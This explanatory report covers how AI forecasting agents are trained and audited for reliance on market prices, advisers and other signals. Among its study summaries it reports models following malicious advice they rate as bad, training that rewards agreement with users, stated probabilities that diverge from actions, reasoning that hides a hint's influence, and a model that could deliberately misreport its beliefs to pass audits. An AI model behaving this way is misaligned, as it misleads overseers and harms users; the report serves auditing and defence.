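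In one study, researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model received both, one or neither of the two relevant paragraphs, in equal shares, so it had to judge how well its evidence supported an answer. This is close to weighing a source, although the evidence was incomplete rather than dishonest. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

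| Training | Right answers | Confidence gap | Gap on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost removed the gap with little loss of accuracy. Prompting helped much less. When the researchers asked the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty first, its gap fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

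The gap of 0.21 in the last column is half that of the untrained model, but it would still be large enough to change many decisions. An agent that is well calibrated on quiz questions may therefore still be poorly calibrated about port strikes.

### Training forecasters on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 settled Polymarket questions. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes would have let it memorise the outcomes.

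The training method can remove the incentive for honest forecasts that the scoring rule provides. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model has produced two forecasts, 90% and 100%. By the Brier score, the 100% forecast is better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast is better on average. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the spread makes the 0.01 gain count as much as the 0.19 loss, so training favors the 100% forecast because it scores better nine times out of ten.

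Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence when they compared four forecasts at a time. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%. But the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both.

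An earlier method, described in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), has a similar weakness in principle. It ranks pairs of a model's own forecasts by how close they came to the outcome, then trains the model to prefer the closer one. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% ranks above one of 10%, but the ranking doesn't reflect how much closer it was.

Turtel and colleagues' best result came from combining seven forecasts from one trained model:

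| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The model's prompts didn't include the market price, so it learned to weigh headlines. Copying the price would have improved its final score by another 0.039, more than the 0.025 it gained from training. If developers add prices to the prompts, a model will probably learn to copy them long before it learns when they are wrong.

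In newer work, models gather their own evidence during training. A review in *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that improved notably on a Metaculus benchmark after training with a Brier reward on about 10,000 questions, but its evidence was gathered before training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a model search the web, read pages and look up financial data while it trained on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. The reward thus affected how the model looked for evidence as well as the probability it gave.

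The trained model also beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in the same setup, but its reported score was 0.254. If that is on the usual Brier scale, always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, so beating those models is little evidence that its forecasts were good enough to use.

### Imitating a Bayesian

Developers can avoid the noise in outcomes by training the model on invented sources. If they know how reliable a source is and what evidence it has, they can calculate the correct estimate with Bayes' rule and train the model to reproduce it. If the correct estimate is 67% and the model answers 70%, they can measure the three-point error from that one question, whether or not there is a strike.

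*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Linlu Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to imitate the updates of a Bayesian model. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether models defer too readily to users, cites this work.

The teacher's assumptions limit how good the student can be. If the teacher treats every forecast as independent, the student will learn to count a market price twice when another forecast copies it. For a real market, nobody knows exactly how much the traders' evidence overlaps with the agent's, so there is no exact answer for the student to imitate.

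A student can have a low training error even if its teacher is bad. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) compares Bayesian teachers with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on two tasks that require choosing informative questions. The language model chose the most informative question 30% of the time in a task about a hidden circuit and 0.2% of the time in one about films. Yet its students had the lowest imitation error because it was "the most predictable teacher".

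### Learning when to take advice

Training a model only to resist bad advice can make it reject good advice too. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that resistance training helped models keep right answers but left them unable to accept corrections, while training them only to accept corrections had the opposite effect. Models trained on both kinds of example did best overall. In teams of one strong and one weak model, the mixed training also gave good results whichever model spoke first.

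More recent models still have trouble with bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised them; it had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

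Helpful advice raised the share of solved tasks by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice +0.54. So they could usually recognize bad advice when asked, but they often followed it anyway. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking an answer and using it.

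Robinson and colleagues' remedy is a program around the model, which needs no training. It makes three separate requests:

1. Work out which action the adviser recommends.
2. Rate that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
3. Choose an action independently, without seeing the advice or the rating.

The program starts with a trust level of 0.5 and raises or lowers it according to the rating. When the two actions differ, it follows the adviser only if the trust level is above the model's usual success rate.

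Robinson and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The table combines their averages to show how many percentage points the agent's success rate under each approach is above or below its rate with no adviser.

| Approach | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning in the prompt | −22.5 | +4.3 |
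| Program with ratings | −4.2 | +2.7 |
| Ignoring all advice | 0 | 0 |

These averages show that the program loses most of the benefit of good advice, although the researchers write that it largely keeps it. On these figures, the program is the best choice only when between about 61% and 68% of advisers are helpful. Below that range, an agent should ignore all advice, and above it, the agent should use no safeguard. The exact limits are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

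The program's formula helps explain this. In a task with a single decision, a positive rating v raises the trust level to 0.5 + v²/4. The average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises it to only 0.57. A model that normally solves 70% of such tasks would need a rating of about 0.9 before it followed the adviser. A faster update would let through more good advice, but also more bad advice when the rating was wrong.

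### When training rewards agreement

Robinson and colleagues suspect that models trust advisers too much because developers train them on human ratings, which can reward agreeing with people. Guo and colleagues studied a simple version of this with a small network and 800 invented questions, each with four possible answers. Some questions came with a hint from either a weak source, which picked answers at random, or a strong source, which was right 47.5% of the time.

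The researchers first trained the network to weigh hints correctly, so that a hint from the weak source changed nothing and one from the strong source added 1 to the log-odds of the named answer. They then gave it the same reward for choosing the hinted answer whichever source the hint came from, and penalised it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best response to this training adds another 1.67 to the log-odds of the hinted answer for both sources. The table shows how that would change the probability of an answer that starts at 25%, if the network's answers without hints stay the same.

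| Source of the hint | Correct probability | After rewarding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, no information | 25% | 64% |
| Strong, right 47.5% of the time | 47.5% | 83% |

After 5,000 updates, hints from the weak source shifted the trained network's answers substantially, and hints from the strong source shifted them more. The network still distinguished between the sources but had come to trust both too much. Its answers to questions without hints also changed, although this stage of training included no such questions.

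Guo and colleagues chose that point in training because the results resembled those of real language models, and they say the experiment doesn't establish why real models follow hints. It also doesn't show how long the shift would last under further training. But it shows that rewarding a model equally for following good and bad sources is enough to create the problem. Rewarding right answers would remove the incentive to follow the weak source, because its hints are right no more often than a guess.

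### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers also write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how they should behave. The document treats tool results, search results and other agents' outputs, including any instructions inside them, as information. Claude "might reasonably trust the outputs of a well-established programming tool" unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

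Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be calibrated. It should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with an official body's position, and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

These passages leave the size of the discount open and give no method for turning a track record into a weight or for recognising that two sources share evidence. A market price is also harder to classify than either of Anthropic's examples. A reliable tool can accurately report a manipulated price, so an agent can trust the tool without trusting the price. Askell and Carlsmith mention that Anthropic's more specific guidelines, some of which it may not publish, might include advice on weighting search results of differing reliability.

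### What a training environment would need

An environment for training this skill could give a model a series of questions with signals from several sources, reveal the outcomes, and use the negative Brier score as the reward. The studies above tested parts of this design, including calibrated rewards, searching during training, and mixtures of good and bad advice. The details below are proposals for extending that work.

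Each series could include a market with a new calibration slope, so that the model has to infer the market's reliability from earlier results. The developers should shuffle the sources' names between series. Otherwise the model could learn to trust a particular name instead of judging each source by its record. Invented sources would allow training against the exact Bayesian answer, and real markets would test whether the skill transfers.

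**Copied signals.** The second model could have its own evidence in some questions, and in others it could have read the market price and added a meaningless adjustment. The agent would have to infer which from the second model's search log. In the port-strike example, the correct estimate is 98% if all the evidence is separate but 78% if the second model only copied the market. An agent that always answered 98% would lose an average of 0.04 per question in the copied cases.

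Ordinary training data contain too few examples to teach an agent to handle sources that turn bad. If manipulation makes 1% of prices wrong by 30 points, trusting every price adds only 0.0009 to a model's average squared error, the same as being three points off on every question. Developers could add more manipulated prices, but the model might then discount accurate prices too heavily.

Suppose manipulation causes half of the sudden price jumps in training, compared with 5% in reality. After seeing the two warning signs from the earlier example, no news and no price change on a second exchange, the model would estimate a 93% chance of manipulation instead of 42%. Its estimate of a strike would be 42% instead of 57%, and it would wrongly keep the cargo on course. The developers could avoid this by varying the share of manipulated prices in training and giving the model that share, so that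 it learns to use the figure it is given instead of memorising one.

The training environment could subtract a small penalty from the model's reward each time it checks an outside source, so that it learns when checking is worthwhile. If the model's estimate is 67%, calling a port contact who is right 80% of the time improves its expected Brier score by 0.073. If its estimate is 95%, the same call improves the score by only 0.005. With a penalty of 0.02, the model should call in the first case but not in the second. If the model will face only one kind of decision, a reward based on its actual costs would be better, because the Brier score also rewards checks that can't change what the model does.

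## How can an agent's reliance on outside signals be audited?

An auditor can measure reliance by running the agent twice with the same question, news, settlement rules and costs, changing only the signal, and comparing the agent's estimates and actions. The same method can test the effect of the source's name or stated reliability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), for example, gives models the same sentence either as something they have learned or as something someone said.

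Suppose the auditor changes the market price in the port-strike example from 50% to 70%, and the agent's estimate rises from 45% to 60%. The estimate moved 15 points for a 20-point change in price, a response of 0.75. In log-odds, the response is:

(log-odds of 60% − log-odds of 45%) / (log-odds of 70% − log-odds of 50%) = 0.61/0.85 = 0.72

Whether 0.72 is right depends on the market. If the price is calibrated and reflects evidence that the agent lacks, the response should be 1. If the market is overconfident, with a calibration slope of 0.72, then 0.72 is correct. If the price contains nothing new, the response should be 0.

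The price change also changed the action, since the agent keeps the cargo on course at 45% and reroutes it at 60%. If the agent responds at a constant rate between those prices, it starts rerouting when the price passes about 57%, so a manipulator would have to push the price that far.

Psychologists use a different measure, which requires the agent's own estimate before it saw the signal:

weight on advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate)

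A weight of 0 means the agent ignored the advice, and 1 means it adopted it. If the agent's own estimate was 40%, its weight on the market was 0.67 if it moved to 60% at a price of 70%, and 0.5 if it moved to 45% at a price of 50%. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the agent's own estimate. At a price of 41%, a random one-point change in the final estimate would change the weight by 1.

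*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets on how people take advice. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser was described as poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it was good. An agent shouldn't copy these weights, because the right weight depends on what information the source has.

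An average weight can also hide very different behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that an average of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully otherwise. If two agents' final estimates both average 60%, one might report 60% every time, while the other might copy the market's 70% two thirds of the time and keep its own 40% the rest. The first agent always reroutes and the second reroutes two thirds of the time, so the auditor should repeat each run and look at the individual results.

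The auditor should also compare sources on the same questions. In the three models that Guo and colleagues tested, a friend's hint and a dog's hint had the most influence on largely the same questions (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89). A source could therefore look influential just because it was tested on questions where the model is easily swayed.

These tests give the agent the price, so they miss an agent that never looks for one. In an experiment with 69 people in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), some participants didn't seek an AI's advice when getting it took an extra step.

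### Six tests

The next table gives tests for an agent whose own estimate is 40%.

| Test | What the agent learns | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Useless source | A model says 85%, but strikes have been equally common after its high and low forecasts | 40% |
| Reversed source | A model says 85%, but strikes have followed only 15% of such forecasts | 22% |
| Duplicated source | The market price is 70%, and a news site then repeats it | 70% both times |
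| Stale signal | The price is 70%, but the agent has seen everything the traders had, plus later news | 40% |
| Planted price move | The price jumps from 40% to 70% with no news, and a second exchange hasn't moved | 57% |
| Reliable source that disagrees | A calibrated market with all of the agent's evidence, and more, says 70% | 70% |

The 22% depends on the assumption that the model's evidence is separate from the agent's. The 57% is based on the earlier assumptions about how often manipulation happens and what it looks like, so the auditor has to give the agent those figures. In the duplicated and planted tests, a genuine market price reflects all of the agent's evidence.

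An agent that ignored every signal would pass only the useless and stale tests, and in the last test it would wrongly keep the cargo on course. An agent that copied every signal would pass only the duplicated and last tests. The auditor should also pair the planted move with a genuine one, in which a news report explains the jump and the second exchange moves too. In that case the chance of manipulation is below 1%, and the agent should move its estimate to about 70%.

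The last test needs two versions, one that shows the agent its earlier estimate and one that hides it, because Kumaran and colleagues found that a model that readily follows advice when its estimate is hidden can stick to that estimate when it is shown. The auditor should also repeat the tests whenever the agent's underlying model changes. Kawada and Kellis found that no rule based on the source alone was optimal for any of the nine models in one of their analyses, since the value of advice also depends on how well the model does without it.

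### Signals that the agent throws away

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) varied only the description of a source. Models had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. They observed one chip directly and received another participant's report of the colour of a second.

Bayes' rule gives the correct response. If 80% of the chips in one urn are red and 80% in the other are blue, seeing a red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 4. A participant's report of a red chip should multiply those odds by 2.1 if the participant is right 80% of the time, leave them unchanged if the participant is right half the time, and divide them by 4 if the participant is always wrong.

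Models often treated the report as worthless, and how often depended on how the participant was described. In the most extreme case, a model dismissed reports from a participant described as Black 46% of the time, compared with 9% for one described as white. When models judged a participant's reliability, they gave the Black participant slightly more trust, so an audit of those cases alone would have missed the gap in dismissals.

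Suppose a model assigns both participants a reliability of 80% when it judges them and 50% when it dismisses the report. At those dismissal rates, their average reliability is 66% and 77%. The average can hide the difference in dismissal rates if the model trusts the more often dismissed participant more in the other cases, so an auditor should report the dismissal rate separately. An agent might similarly discard prices from an exchange because of its name.

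Warning the models that reports were sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the dismissal rate. Telling them after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true worked better, and the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 in four of five model configurations.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Asking the agent how much the price influenced it would be easier, but its answer may not match what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities explain their choices. In one conversation, they gave a model evidence about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a disease. In another, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

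If an agent's stated probability reflects everything it is using to predict an outcome, its choice should provide no further information about that outcome. Suppose an agent states a 60% chance of a strike in each of 100 disputes but reroutes in only 50 of them. If 36 of those 50 end in strikes, compared with 24 of the other 50, its choices contain information that the stated 60% leaves out.

All 16 combinations of four model configurations and four medical tasks failed this test, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. Predicting illness from the model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A second test checked whether choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. Nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated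 model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. An auditor should therefore record both the action and the estimate in every run, because a price could change the action without changing the estimate.

Models' explanations also omit some influences on their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

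A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined cases where a model's answer matched a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but its final answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. These figures are rough, because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and included wrong answers that the models might have given without the hint. Still, an auditor who reads only the final answer will miss many influences.

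A model's explanations contain some information about what drove its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two OpenAI models to have particular preferences, and the weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that guided their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that, in 61% of cases, the factor a model named as decisive was the one that best explained its choices.

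Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, show how to test many influences at once. They asked twelve models to choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned prices, ratings and other features. On average, being first in the list helped a hotel about as much as a price cut of $12 a night, but the models didn't mention list position in their reasons. An auditor could randomise the exchange's price and name and the order of the sources, then measure the effect of each.

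### What a decision log should hold

To reconstruct a decision later, an auditor needs a record that the agent made at the time and can't edit afterwards.

| Entry | Port-strike example |
|---|---|
| Signal | 70%, with the best offers and the settlement rules |
| Time | When the agent read the price, and when the last trade took place |
| Source version | The exchange and contract, or the exact version of a model and the prompt it received |
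| Own estimate before the signal | 40%, with the evidence behind it |
| Weight | 0.67, with the reason for it |
| Final estimate and action | 60%, reroute, with the costs that set the 50% threshold |
| Outcome | Strike or no strike, and when the answer became known |

The agent has to log its own estimate before it sees the price, because it can't reliably work out afterwards what it would have estimated without the price. The log should also hold a copy of the evidence as it stood at the time. Governments revise economic statistics, so Tiwari and colleagues used the figures available on each forecast date. Likewise, they let an outcome affect later weights only after it had become public.

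Financial rules already require parts of this record. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep a record of every order for five years. Firms that use any trading algorithm must also record who made each material change to the software, and when. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have asked banks since 2011, through guidance, to document their models and compare forecasts with outcomes. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. None of these rules specifically covers the agent's estimate before it saw a signal, and an ordinary freight-booking agent would probably fall outside all of them.

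### Scoring reliance without judging by luck

If the agent trusts the market and raises its probability of a strike from 40% to 60%, and there is no strike, its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.36. Trusting the market may still have been reasonable. For a single decision, the auditor can check only whether the agent made good use of what it knew at the time.

When the log covers many decisions, the auditor can use Tiwari and colleagues' formula for combining two forecasts to calculate which weight would have worked best. Suppose the log holds 100 disputes in which the agent moved from 40% to 60% after seeing a price of 70%, and 58 ended in strikes. The strike rate was 18 points above the agent's own estimate and the price was 30 points above it, so the best weight was 0.18/0.30, or 0.6, and the agent's weight of 0.67 was slightly too high. Moving to 60% still improved its average Brier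 score by 0.032. Rerouting every time cost $10 million, while staying on course would have cost $11.6 million. An auditor who judged each case by its outcome would have counted the 42 reroutes that weren't followed by a strike as mistakes.

Chance could move the best weight by about 0.3 in either direction, so these disputes don't show that 0.67 was too high. The auditor should include every logged decision, because a sample chosen after complaints would contain too many cases where the market was wrong.

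### When a back-test leaks the answer

Outcomes take time to arrive, so developers often test agents on past events. In such a back-test, the agent is supposed to use only information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this fails.

One problem with testing an agent on past questions is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a developer in 2026 uses only questions that have already been settled, and one of them is "Will the dockworkers strike before 2030?" The answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be settled until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and 10% in another, had this problem.

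Web search can leak answers too. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages published before each of 393 questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer, often because the page had been updated later or a sidebar showed newer headlines. On 93 questions with such a page, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong clues or the answer.

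A model may also remember the outcome from its training, which is particularly misleading in an audit of reliance. Suppose the market price implied a 70% chance of a strike, no strike happened, and a faint memory of this moves the model's forecast halfway to the truth, to 35%. Its squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.12, and the model seems to have wisely distrusted the market. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth always brings 75% of the benefit of full recall, and that the benefit is largest where the outcome surprised the crowd.

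The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models using only events after the cutoff, and four still seemed to have leaks. Even without leakage, models score better on events soon after the cutoff because they have more information about the period just before it. Zhang and Stadie instead look for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. They found one clear sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5.

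Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model can find old market prices or crowd forecasts and copy them. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the agent forecasts well without the market.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences against leaks: date filters on searches, a language model that checks the search results, date limits on other tools, and a block on pages that settle the questions. These don't remove what the forecasting model remembers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to respect a cutoff date doesn't work either. That paper's system checks the date behind each claim in the model's reasoning and regenerates the forecast from the claims that pass.

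Memory can also distort the test that changes only the price. A model that has memorized that there was no strike may barely respond to a higher price, which would make it look unresponsive to prices in general. The auditor can avoid this by using invented disputes or unsettled ones. Invented disputes also let the auditor calculate the correct response exactly, while unsettled ones show how the agent handles real prices and news.
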